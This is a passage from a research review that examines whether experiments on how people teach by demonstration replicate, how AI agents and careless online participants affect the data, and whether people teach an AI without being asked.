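Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates. The abstract of their preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed AI detection tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent and also wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people online, agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants. But people may be less careful online than in a room with a researcher, so the tests might wrongly flag more of them, which would make the true figures lower. Both studies found that rates differ greatly between platforms, so a researcher's choice of platform matters a lot.

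### Which teaching data are most at risk?

None of these studies involved a teaching task, so applying their results to teaching experiments is an inference. Typed explanations are probably the most vulnerable to chatbot use. A participant can paste "explain to a beginner which tiles are safe" into a chatbot and get a better lesson than she would have written. In the keystroke study, people who outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Language-model answers are also more alike. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, the summaries that a classifier attributed to models had a homogeneity score of 45.6%, against 27.1% for the human ones. An experiment on how people explain things could therefore overstate both how well they teach and how similar their explanations are.

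Movements through a grid are probably safer, because it is quicker to press the arrow keys than to ask a chatbot for directions. An agent that controls the browser could still fake them. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suspected that bots had got into one of their own reaction-time datasets on Prolific. Andrey Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that a similar dataset collected offline showed the same odd patterns, and that building a bot for a single task wouldn't pay. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted his criticism of their evidence but showed videos of bots doing three typical behavioral tasks. They had made the bots just by writing prompts, which weakens his argument about cost. So participants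 could fake movement data, but there is no good evidence that they are doing so on a large scale.

### What careless participants do to the results

Careless participants usually want to finish quickly. In a grid task, that means taking a short route to the goal, as people in the Do condition do anyway. Carelessness in the Show condition therefore tends to hide a true difference between the two conditions.

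The route-choice task gives an example. People in the Do condition took the clearer route in an average of 1.05 rounds out of 3. Suppose that people who followed the Show instruction took it in 2.0 rounds, but 20% of the Show group ignored the instruction and just played. The average for the whole Show group would be

$$0.8\times2.0+0.2\times1.05=1.81$$

The difference between the groups would shrink by 20%, from 0.95 to 0.76. Ho and colleagues observed an average of 1.82, almost exactly this number. That doesn't prove that 20% of people ignored the instruction, because the average would be the same if everybody followed it a little less consistently.

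Mixing two kinds of people also makes the group more varied, which makes the difference harder to detect. If the true difference is one standard deviation, a 20% share of people who ignore the instruction adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the Show group's variance. The difference in standard deviations becomes

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{(1+1.16)/2}}\approx0.77$$

A study would need about 70% more participants to detect this as reliably. Simulations in the keystroke study showed a similar pattern for a smaller problem. When 9% of participants cheated, observed effects shrank by 10% and the required sample grew by up to 30%.

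Carelessness can also exaggerate a difference. Someone who presses keys at random visits more colors and goes back over more tiles, both signs of teaching in the colored-tile task. If the longer instructions in the Show condition confused more people, some of the apparent teaching could be confusion. But a finding by Ho and colleagues counts against this explanation. The planning model can represent more random behavior, and it still couldn't account for the Show group's paths.

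Participants who guess what the experimenter wants and provide it can inflate the difference between the Show and Do groups. Researchers can also inflate it by removing people from the Show group who didn't seem to be teaching, since nobody is removed from the Do group for that reason. It is safer to ask everyone a comprehension question before splitting them into groups and to exclude only those who fail it. Automated agents might inflate the difference too, because a capable agent would probably follow the instruction to teach more consistently than a person.

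### How do these people compare with those who supply training data?

Mechanical Turk workers also produced real training data. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), the platform's jobs included data labeling and content moderation as well as surveys and research. The participants in the teaching experiments are therefore fairly representative of one important group, crowd workers who label data for small payments, although labelers aren't usually asked to teach.

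These annotators have the same reasons to use a chatbot. Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) who had noticed language-model use in their crowdsourced data, 56.8% excluded the affected responses and 27.3% kept them with a label. A missed case adds noise to one result in a psychology experiment, but in training data it may lead an AI system to learn from another AI system's output while its designers think it is learning from people.

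Robot operators and ordinary users are probably less like the participants. An operator may spend many hours with the controls and can watch the robot succeed or fail, so her mistakes are more likely to come from the task's difficulty than from inattention. Ordinary users aren't paid or screened, but they usually care about the answer they asked for. They also include people Mechanical Turk samples mostly missed, such as older adults.

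Researchers can no longer recruit from the original pool, because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. New studies will have to use another platform, perhaps one with more attentive participants. If they find a larger difference between the Do and Show conditions, it might only mean that more people read the instructions.

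## Have the findings been replicated?

Four papers by two teams report the colored-tile result, but all four use the same 58 demonstrators. Replication needs new participants, so together the papers provide only one independent sample.

### One sample in four papers

Ho and colleagues collected the demonstrations for their 2016 paper. In 2018, they fitted a new model to the same demonstrations and said they were reusing them. Milli and Dragan also say that their data come from the 2016 experiment. They report sixty participants, including the two whom Ho and colleagues had dropped for missing data, so a reader who compares sample sizes could mistake theirs for a different group. The public code confirms that the data are the same. Mark Ho's repository, *Teaching with and Learning from Demonstration*, has a file of demonstrations labeled as experiment 2 of the 2016 paper, and Smitha Milli's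 repository lists the same file with the same label.

The 2020 paper is less clear about its reuse of data. A note at the front calls the 2016 and 2018 papers preliminary versions of the work, but when Ho and colleagues describe the colored-tile experiment, they do not mention that they have already published the data. The experiment matches the 2016 one in every detail, including 60 recruits, two lost to missing data, 29 people in each condition, and the same pay.

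The best evidence that the sample is the same comes from the observer study. For the tests on how confident the observers felt, the 2018 and 2020 papers both report t(57.2) = 3.59 for the demonstrator's instructions and t(1790.8) = 4.08 for the observer's own. Two separate groups of about 1,850 people would not match that closely, so the observers are the same people. Since the 2018 observers watched the 2016 demonstrations, the demonstrators must be the same too.

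Papers that share a sample can still correct each other's analysis, and the later papers did deal with the flexibility of the teaching model much better than the first one. But they can't correct for bad luck in who took part. If a few unusually keen teachers were assigned by chance to the Show condition in 2016, their data are in all four papers. If there was a 5% chance of getting the original result by luck, four independent studies would all get it by luck about once in 160,000 times (0.05⁴). Four analyses of one sample could all be wrong together nearly as often as a single analysis.

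### Which studies tested new teachers?

Three experiments compared people in the Do and Show conditions on a grid, with 59 people in the route-choice task, 58 in the colored-tile task and 80 in the jumper-tile task. All three come from two papers by the same team, Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil. The 2016 paper doesn't say whether a worker could take part in both of its experiments, so some people may be counted twice among its 117 demonstrators.

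The jumper-tile task is a conceptual replication of claim 1, that people change their behavior when told to teach. Nosek and Errington would probably call it a generalizability test, because if the Show group had not taken more risky jumps, Ho and colleagues could have blamed the points lost on those jumps and kept believing the colored-tile result. The positive result still makes claim 1 more credible, because it came from new participants and a harder test.

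The closest thing to a conceptual replication by another team is a study by Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022), which compared how expert pianists play when teaching and when performing. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites it and the 2016 paper together as work on how teaching by demonstration differs from ordinary goal-directed behavior. The 2022 study does not repeat the 2016 one, since piano pieces and colored tiles have little in common.

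Other recent studies recruited new teachers but had no Do condition. They can test claim 2, that people teach as the models predict, but not whether the instruction to teach had any effect.

One of them, *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs* (Vélez, Chen and colleagues, 2023), scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples to teach learners the answers to abstract multiple-choice questions. The model that best described their choices picks the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the right answer. The idea is the same as in the grid experiments, but the task is closer to Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game. The teachers also predicted how well learners would do, and their predictions closely tracked the scores of 140 new people who saw the examples.

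While the teachers were choosing, activity in brain regions that specialize in thinking about other people rose and fell with the model's estimate of the learner's belief. The grid experiments can't show whether teachers reason about what a learner will infer. The brain data are evidence that they do, but not proof, because anything that varies with the learner's belief, such as how easy a question is to teach, might produce a similar pattern. The sample was also small, at 28 teachers, though each made many choices.

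Ham and colleagues' own study is the largest of this kind with a known number of teachers. They asked 151 people on Prolific to teach patterns of beads by making a sample necklace, and 295 others tried to learn from the necklaces. They preregistered both parts, filing their plans before collecting the data, and had aimed for 150 teachers. This rules out some ways researchers can fool themselves, such as stopping data collection when the result looks good.

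The teaching model described the necklaces better than a model that picks at random from all the necklaces containing the right patterns. But people don't choose at random when they aren't teaching. Someone making a necklace for herself might also prefer a simple, regular one. Ham and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a model that favors simplicity for its own sake, which did worse than the teaching model. A comparison with people who made necklaces without teaching anyone would have been a better test.

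*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, a 2025 preprint led by the psychologist Sev Harootonian, gives a more mixed answer on claim 2. It includes three experiments, the last two preregistered. Some participants taught as though they were working out what the learner knew, and others seemed to use simpler rules of thumb. *Nature Human Behaviour* has accepted the paper, according to *July 2026* (2026), a news post from Princeton's Niv Lab.

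Two further studies resemble replications but are not. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had people teach each other concepts in live online games, but to compare demonstrations with language. Their first experiment had 416 participants, including learners. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, used a task from earlier research on human teachers, but with language models as the teachers.

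The table lists the studies and whether each one replicates the Do and Show result.

| Study | Teachers | Setting | Task | New teachers? | Preregistered? | Replication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2016 | 59 | Mechanical Turk | Route to a goal | Yes | None reported | Original |
| Ho and colleagues, 2016 | 58 | Mechanical Turk | Colored tiles | Yes | None reported | Original |
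| Ho and colleagues, 2018 | Same 58 | Mechanical Turk | Colored tiles | No, only observers | None reported | Neither |
| Milli and Dragan, 2019 | Same 58 | Mechanical Turk | Colored tiles | No | None reported | Neither |
| Ho and colleagues, 2020 | Same 58 | Mechanical Turk | Colored tiles | No | None reported | Neither |
| Ho and colleagues, 2020 | 80 | Mechanical Turk | Jumper tiles (causal) | Yes | None reported | Conceptual, same team |
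| Vélez and colleagues, 2023 | 28 | Brain scanner | Choosing examples | Yes | Unclear | Conceptual, claim 2 only |
| Sumers and colleagues, 2023 | Part of 416 | Live online game | Demonstration or language | Yes | Unclear | Neither |
| Ham and colleagues, 2025 | 151 | Prolific | Bead patterns | Yes | Yes | Conceptual, claim 2 only |
| *Mentalizing and heuristics*, 2025 | Three experiments | Behavioral experiments | Choosing what to teach | Yes | Last two | Conceptual, claim 2 only |
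| Harootonian and colleagues, 2026 | No people | Language models | Choosing what to reveal | No | Unclear | Neither |

None of these studies is a direct replication, and several share researchers. Cushman worked on the brain-imaging study and the grid experiments, Vélez on the brain-imaging study and the necklaces, and Ho on the live games and the language-model study. This overlap doesn't make the results wrong, but researchers who work together tend to write similar instructions and build similar tasks. If something about the usual setup encourages people to behave as the model predicts, an outside team would be more likely to notice.

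### What would a direct replication probably find?

Replications in psychology often fail. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. Almost all of the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large on average. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples. They confirmed 13, and the average effect was again about half the original.

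One of the findings they failed to replicate is close to the subject of teaching. Kidd and Castano reported in 2013 that reading a little literary fiction makes people better at judging what others think and feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The replication found no such benefit.

Effects shrink in replications partly because small studies often reach significance only when they overestimate the effect. With 29 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.53 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were 0.43, every significant result would be an overestimate, and nonsignificant results might never be published.

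The teaching experiments are probably more likely to replicate than the average study. In the 2015 project, 20 of the 32 effects with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated, and the main results for route choice and jumper tiles are in that range. The manipulation is also much more direct than having people read a few pages of fiction, because the instructions ask for the behavior that the researchers measure. It would be surprising if most people ignored them.

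The team's own results don't show the usual shrinkage either. The jumper-tile task had more people than the colored-tile task, and the difference in jumps was about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 for the variety of colors. If the true difference had been 0.43 in all three tasks, the chance of three significant results would have been only about 1 in 15. (It would have been somewhat higher in practice, because the researchers had several measures to look at in each task.)

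A direct replication would probably find that people act differently when told to teach. Particular signs of teaching, such as looping and swerving, are less certain to reappear.

 

### How many people would it need?

The entropy result shows how to work out the sample size. Dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation gives a standardized difference, d, which researchers can calculate from the t statistic. With 29 people in each group,

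$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 3.27\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{29}} \approx 0.86$$

Given how often effects turn out half as large, a cautious team would plan for d = 0.43. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. The number of people per group is then

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.43^2} \approx 85$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The team would need about 170 people in all. An exact repeat of the original study, with 29 people per group, would have only a little over a one-in-three chance of finding an effect of this size, so failing to find one would mean very little.

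Even 85 may be too few. The 95% confidence interval for the original difference runs from about 0.3 to 1.4, and a study designed to detect a difference at the low end would need about 150 people per group.

A popular rule of thumb, from the behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn, is to recruit 2.5 times as many people as the original study. For the colored-tile task this gives 2.5 × 58 = 145 people in all, which has about a 73% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43. But the rule is meant for the case where the effect doesn't exist, when it gives the replication about an 80% chance of showing that any effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. A team that wants to be prepared whether or not the effect exists should use the larger of the two numbers, 170.

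This would be cheap. At the original pay rates, 170 people would earn about $1,100 in total even if nobody lost a point, not counting the platform's fees.

### Why more participants are not enough

Everyone in the colored-tile task demonstrated on the same grid from the same starting place, and only the rules about which colors were safe changed from round to round. If that grid makes detours unusually easy, the difference between the Show and Do conditions will be unusually large, and testing more people on the same grid won't correct it.

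Suppose the difference varies from grid to grid with a standard deviation of τ, and each person plays on k grids. Measured in standard deviations between people, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{k}}$$

Adding participants reduces the error from sampling participants but not the error from the choice of grid. With 85 people per group and a hypothetical between-grid standard deviation (τ) of 0.2, a single grid gives a standard error of 0.25, so a true difference of 0.43 is 1.7 standard errors from zero. With eight grids the standard error falls to 0.17, and the same difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero. The jumper-tile task used eight grids, each with strong and weak jumpers, which is another reason to give it more weight.

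The analysis also has to allow for this variation. The 2020 paper's statistical model for the colored tiles lets some sets of rules attract more colored-tile visits than others, but it assumes that being told to teach adds the same amount under all of them. Ham and colleagues let the difference between human and model teachers vary across their 18 sets of bead patterns, which is safer when the conclusion is meant to cover untested patterns.

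Studies of whether teaching helps learners need many demonstrators for the same reason. The 2018 experiment had about 1,850 observers, but they watched only 58 demonstrators, so the test of the observers' instructions has about 1,791 degrees of freedom and the test of the demonstrators' instructions has about 57.

The 2018 figures also show how much this matters. The benefit of Show demonstrations was 0.40 on the scale that the regression uses, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, with a standard error of 0.11. Demonstrators differed from each other with a standard deviation of 0.33 on the same scale. With 29 demonstrators per group, those differences alone produce a standard error of

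$$0.33\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{29}} \approx 0.09$$

Even an unlimited number of new observers would therefore reduce the standard error only from 0.11 to 0.09. With 85 new demonstrators per group and the same number of observers per demonstrator as before, it would fall to about 0.06.

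## Would people teach if nobody asked them to?

A larger replication of the grid experiment would still not test claim 4, that people teach without being told to, because everyone in the Show condition was told to teach.

Besides the instruction, Ho and colleagues gave the Show group a partner who would watch their moves, the promise of a bonus tied to his score, and the knowledge that he couldn't see their points. Comparing the Show and Do conditions can't show which of these four differences matters.

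The bonus alone might be enough to make people teach without being asked. In the jumper-tile task, a Show participant earned 100 points more if her partner answered correctly, and she lost only 2.5 points on average by having a strong jumper jump over a red tile. Someone who cared only about money would therefore have had a good reason to make the jump if it made her partner more than 2.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly.

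In the colored-tile task, the bonus didn't depend on the partner, but participants expected his points to count. Because it was their beliefs while playing that could affect their moves, the fixed payment weakens the incentive only for people who suspected it.

Hiding the points matters because the partner then has to judge from her choices whether purple is safe. If he could see the score, he would know this as soon as she stepped on purple without losing anything, and going back and forth over it would teach him nothing more. Because he can't see it, each further visit is more evidence that she didn't step there by mistake. People may also take more care or show off when they know someone will look, so an audience could change their behavior even if they aren't trying to teach.

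The teaching model predicts what a demonstrator will do given how much she wants to change the learner's beliefs, but it doesn't predict how much she will want to. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a rational human teaches whenever doing so raises the shared payoff, even if nobody asks her to. Claim 4 is therefore a prediction of the theory behind some AI designs, but an open question for the theory that the grid experiments tested.

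### An experiment that would separate the ingredients

Six groups would be enough. Everyone with a partner would learn that he will play on a new grid afterwards.

| Group | Does a partner watch? | Can he see the points? | Do his points add to the bonus? | Request to show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do | No | No partner | No | No |
| Watched, points visible | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Watched | Yes | No | No | No |
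| Watched, with bonus | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Asked | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Show | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The "Watched, with bonus" group is the most important for claim 4, because these people have a reason to teach but are not asked to. If they play like the Do group, the standard result depends on the request. If they play like the Show group, the request is unnecessary, at least when there is a bonus. The "Watched" group tests whether people will teach without being asked or paid extra.

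A group whose partner already knows which colors are safe would be worth adding, because people should stop making detours for him if they are teaching but continue if they are performing for an audience.

The experiment would have to be large. The estimate of 85 people per group assumed a true difference of 0.43 standard deviations between Do and Show, and the effect without a request may well be smaller. If it is half as large, the team needs

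$$n = \frac{15.7}{0.215^2} \approx 340$$

people per group, or about 2,040 in all. At the original pay rates they would earn up to about $13,000. The team should also recruit real partners, pay people according to their partners' actual scores, and ask participants at the end whether they believed that their partners existed.

### Are participants just doing what the experimenter wants?

Martin Orne, the psychiatrist who popularized the idea of demand characteristics in the 1960s, gave people large stacks of sheets of addition problems. They kept working for hours, even when instructed to tear up each sheet after finishing it. Orne concluded that people in experiments try to be good participants and look for cues about what that involves.

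The possibility that participants teach only because they are asked to is hardly an objection to claim 1, which describes people doing what the experimenter asks. It is a serious problem for claim 4, because people who demonstrate something at home or at work usually have no experimenter to please. How much it matters for claim 2, that people change their behavior as the models predict, depends on how much the instruction reveals about the predicted behavior. An instruction to teach gives participants a goal, but the models predict how they will pursue it, and participants can only comply with a prediction if something suggests it to them.

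The instructions in the colored-tile task strongly suggest which tiles to step on. If a participant is asked to show her partner that orange and blue are safe, the obvious response is to step on orange and blue, which doesn't require thinking about what he will infer. The greater variety of colors in the Show condition is therefore weak evidence for the model's account of how people choose.

The jumper-tile instructions reveal much less. Participants learned that their partner would have to say whether the jumpers were strong or weak. This does not suggest that a jump over a red tile is more convincing than a jump over a harmless one. Someone who only wanted to look helpful could have jumped many times over harmless tiles, but the Show group also took a larger share of risky jumps.

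The risky jumps may also have come from the practice rounds. Ho and colleagues designed the 16 practice grids so that nobody could try a jumper without risking a red tile. Participants had learned the answer by taking risks, and some may have shown their partners what had worked for them. That would still be teaching, but they wouldn't need to think about what a partner infers from a willingness to take risks.

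None of the models that Ho and colleagues compared describes someone who simply repeats what she did in practice. The practice and teaching explanations do predict different behavior, though. Someone repeating her practice should jump over red tiles whether the jumpers are strong or weak, whereas on Ho and colleagues' reasoning a demonstrator would try it only with strong jumpers. The comparison that favored the full model used separate predictions for strong and weak jumpers, which is some evidence against the practice explanation. A direct test would be better, and it could use the public data.

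The unpredicted swerving in the route-choice task is some evidence that participants weren't guessing the hypothesis. They were probably following their own ideas about how to show something.

Orne recommended asking people to read the instructions, without doing the experiment, and say how they would behave. This would be an easy check on the jumper-tile task. If hardly any readers mention jumping over red tiles, the wording probably doesn't suggest it.

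### A cooking game with two robots

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) came closer to leaving out the instruction in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mostly about a faster way to compute good strategies for the cooperative game. In their example, a human and a robot prepare a meal together, and only the human knows whether it should be a sandwich or tomato soup. In the best solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup, because no sandwich needs them, and does nothing on her first turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup.

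In Malik and colleagues' simulations, the human and robot made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the human taught. When she didn't, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she made mistakes. The robot's training made much less difference. These results indicate that most of the advantage would disappear if real people didn't teach.

To find out whether people would teach without being asked, the researchers ran a study with 12 people aged 18 to 25, ten of them men and ten with a technical background. Each person played with two virtual robots. One used the cooperative strategy, which assumes the human will teach. The other used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the human is just doing the task. The robot moved first, and the human saw its move before choosing their own. Each could add one ingredient per step, and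 there were two steps, so the human couldn't finish the recipe alone. The number of possible recipes ranged from two to five.

The experimenters didn't tell participants to teach, but they strongly hinted at it. They described one robot as a "student" that expected teaching, and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching participants do the task as well as they could. They also told participants which robot was which, so that they could adapt.

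Over all the games, pairs with the student robot were only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). They did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

The five-recipe result comes from 12 games per robot, because each person played only once with each robot at each level of difficulty. It also doesn't show that people taught. Malik and colleagues measured whether the meal was right and what participants thought of the robots, but did not report how informative people's choices were. The student robot may have done better because people taught it more, or because it made better use of the same choices.

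The most relevant evidence for claim 4 is what participants said afterwards. Many said they behaved much the same with both robots, and one said she had always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If this is accurate, some people taught the observer robot although it didn't expect them to. But people's descriptions of their own strategies are often unreliable, and the student robot may have given them the idea of teaching. Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" in the main text, which is a better description than "strong evidence", the phrase they use in the appendix.

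### When people know that an AI will learn from them

Lauren Treiman, Wouter Kool and Chien-Ju Ho at Washington University in St. Louis ran larger studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who only wants money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones because they seem unfair.

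In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people on Prolific responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In each round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The researchers did not ask them to teach the AI anything, and did not tell them how it would learn.

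In the first experiment, the 110 people who were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the 103 people in the control group (p = 0.01). The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the t statistic. The two groups treated fair offers the same.

These participants may have been acting in their own interest, since a fairer AI might make them better offers later. The second experiment therefore added a group who learned that only other people would encounter the AI. This group rejected unfair offers as often as people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups did so more often than the controls, by about 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations. This time both groups also accepted fewer fair offers, mainly because they turned down more offers of $4.

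These experiments are better than most of those on demonstrations. The researchers preregistered both, and the second is a direct replication of the first with new participants, though by the same team. It had about 100 to 130 people per group, compared with 29 in the colored-tile task.

But the sacrifice in the title was tiny. Participants received 5% of one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. If the six amounts came up equally often, rejecting every unfair offer would have cost an average of about 5 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. They also note that people who trained an AI for others may have hoped that others would do the same for them.

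The webcam makes the result harder to interpret. Only participants who were training an AI saw it, and they saw it in every round. Some may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched rather than because they wanted to teach the AI. A control group that saw the webcam without any mention of training would separate these explanations. Treiman and colleagues suggest that online studies may have weaker demand characteristics than laboratory ones, but they offer this to explain why participants treated human and AI proposers alike. They did not test whether the reminders prompted people to act more fairly.

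Later work by the same team suggests that people aren't calculating what the AI will learn. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from other people. Participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers, which would have let them keep more of the money later.

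*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people again changed their choices to influence an AI, and kept doing so after learning that the training was over. This persistence makes it more likely that the findings matter outside the experiment, but less likely that the behavior is teaching, because by then there was no learner. Participants may have formed a habit, wanted to be consistent, or come to care more about fairness. According to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants. The researchers did not ask them about their motives, and Kool cautioned that people may just have been following their natural tendencies.

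Treiman told Communications of the ACM that "simply introducing the idea of AI" was enough to change behavior, but the team's more recent results are mixed. *Opting In?* (2026), by Treiman, Ho and Kool, imitated the consent notices that people see online. Most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most didn't read how this would work. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, short and detailed notices led to about the same reading times and changes in behavior.

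Reading was voluntary in the first of these experiments, so the information may not have caused the difference; people who chose to read may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Either way, the finding matters for claim 4 because ordinary users are more like people clicking through a notice than people who see a reminder every round. If 20% of users read the notice and their choices shifted by 0.6 standard deviations, the average shift over all users would be only 0.12 standard deviations. That would be easy to miss in a small study, even though a fifth of the data had changed substantially.

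All of these experiments use a single game, and none tests what the grid experiments test. A pedagogic demonstrator makes her actual preferences easier to read, whereas Treiman and colleagues' participants seem to have shown the AI a stronger dislike of unfair offers than they would otherwise have acted on. They may have wanted it to learn this, but an AI that took their choices literally would expect them to turn down money they would normally accept. So people sometimes change their behavior for a learner without being told to, but the change doesn't necessarily make the learner's conclusions more accurate.

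### Teaching outside the laboratory

Parents and older children teach without an experimenter prompting them, so field research is the most natural place to look for spontaneous teaching. Anthropologists disagree about how common it is, in large part because they define teaching differently.

Under a mentalistic definition, a person teaches only if she recognizes that someone lacks knowledge or a skill and intends to help them get it. Biologists needed a definition that didn't require inferring what an animal thinks or intends. In 1992, Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed that an animal teaches if it changes its behavior only in the presence of a naive observer, gains no immediate benefit from doing so, and thereby helps the observer learn something sooner than it otherwise would.

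Adult meerkats meet this standard. They bring young pups dead or disabled scorpions and give older pups livelier ones, so that the pups can practice. When researchers played recordings of older pups' begging calls to a group with young pups, the adults brought more live prey, apparently in response to the calls rather than by working out what the pups knew.

In a 2015 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the anthropologist Michelle Kline defines human teaching as behavior that evolved to help others learn, and sorts it by the problem it solves for the learner. A parent may tolerate a child who wants to watch her work, give him a chance to practice, draw his attention to something, react to what he does, or explain it directly. What the parent is thinking in each case is a separate question.

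Many behaviors count as teaching under Kline's definition but not under the mentalistic one. David Lancy, an anthropologist of childhood, has long argued that deliberate instruction is rare in most societies, and that children mainly learn by watching and joining in. He sees constant teaching by middle-class Western parents as the exception. By contrast, in 2016 Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette found several forms of teaching in videos of infants among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa.

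The teaching researchers report from such societies is often brief and subtle. An adult may put a tool in a child's hand or move it into a better position, then leave the child to carry on. Someone looking for lessons could easily miss this, so Lancy could be right that lessons are rare even if teaching is common.

These observations support claim 4 in a way that the experiments don't, because the teachers had no instructions, no bonus and no screen. But most were adults or older children helping young children they knew well. A parent has a lasting interest in what her child can do, which someone demonstrating a task to a stranger or a machine may not have. Field researchers also seldom see the same person do the same task with and without a learner, the comparison that makes the grid experiments informative.

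In a 2002 study, Rebecca Brand, Dare Baldwin and Leslie Ashburn asked mothers to demonstrate new objects either to their own infants or to another adult. The mothers' movements were simpler, more repetitive and more exaggerated when they demonstrated to infants. Every mother was asked to demonstrate, so the request can't explain the difference. The study shows that people adjust a demonstration to who is watching, but not what the mothers would have done without a request.

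### For whom does claim 4 hold?

Claim 4 is well supported for adults with children in their care, if "teaching" includes brief help as well as lessons. There is no good evidence that this help is as informative as the teaching model predicts.

The evidence is mixed on whether adults online teach without being asked. Many change their choices when they know that an AI will learn from them, but apparently only if they pay attention to that, and they seem to be standing up for a norm more than choosing the most informative action. The cooking game comes closest to testing this with a task to demonstrate, but the study was too small and gave too many hints to provide much evidence.

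Claim 4 remains untested for the standard demonstration task. People who move through a grid, know that a learner is watching and have a stake in what he learns may well teach him without being asked, and the bonus in the jumper-tile task is large enough to give a self-interested person a strong reason to. But nobody appears to have tested people under these conditions, so a system that interprets unprompted behavior as deliberate teaching relies on an assumption that the grid experiments can't support.

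## Do results from toy tasks carry over to harder teaching?

Even when experimenters ask people to teach, the material is usually very easy. A demonstrator in the colored-tile task has to convey three yes-or-no facts to a partner who knows that these are all there is to learn. Most real teaching is harder, so it matters which findings depend on the task being easy.

### What the grid tasks settle in advance

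The colored-tile task allows eight sets of rules, and every demonstrator practiced before she taught, so she knew exactly what her partner might get wrong. The detours that the teaching model predicts depend on this knowledge. If a learner is wondering whether purple tiles are safe, watching the demonstrator walk over one shows him that they are, but if he thinks the tiles must be visited in a certain order, the same walk might convince him of that instead.

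Practice of this kind may also improve teaching. In two experiments in Stanciu's (2022) doctoral thesis, *The Feasibility of Human Teaching by Sampling and the Challenges of Learning*, people taught a category better if they had first learned it actively, by choosing which items to ask about. Ho and colleagues' demonstrators learned the rules by trial and error, which is also active learning.

Both partners also see the whole grid in the same colors, and a detour only looks deliberate to someone who can see the shorter route. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested what happens when teacher and learner see different things in *Show or Tell?*. In their game, the learner steered a robot to collect objects whose value depended on shape and color. All the teachers saw the values, but only some saw the shapes and colors. When teachers without that view typed messages, their learners averaged 59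 points, the same as people with no teacher, compared with 100 when the teacher could see everything. Learners who watched demonstrations scored about the same either way (105 and 98). A mismatch in views may therefore hurt demonstrations less than explanations, although learners who watched demonstrations tended to learn that circles are good and miss the best combination of shape and color.

The grid tasks have no time limit, so a demonstrator can plan an informative path. In the robot game, each round lasted 8 seconds. The demonstrators' own points didn't count, so they could have picked up a single object to show its value. Most of them played for the highest score instead, and their totals did not differ significantly from those of 56 people who played alone and could see the values.

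Sumers and colleagues' comparison of showing and doing is one of the few outside Ho and colleagues' three experiments, and it found no sign of teaching. Scores are a crude measure, since the Do and Show groups in the colored-tile task also won about the same number of points but took different paths. However, Sumers and colleagues also examined the rounds in which demonstrators scored less than they could have, and found no clear strategy. Time pressure may have prevented teaching, or good play may already have been informative, because a good player heads for the valuable objects. Varying the time limit would help to separate these explanations.

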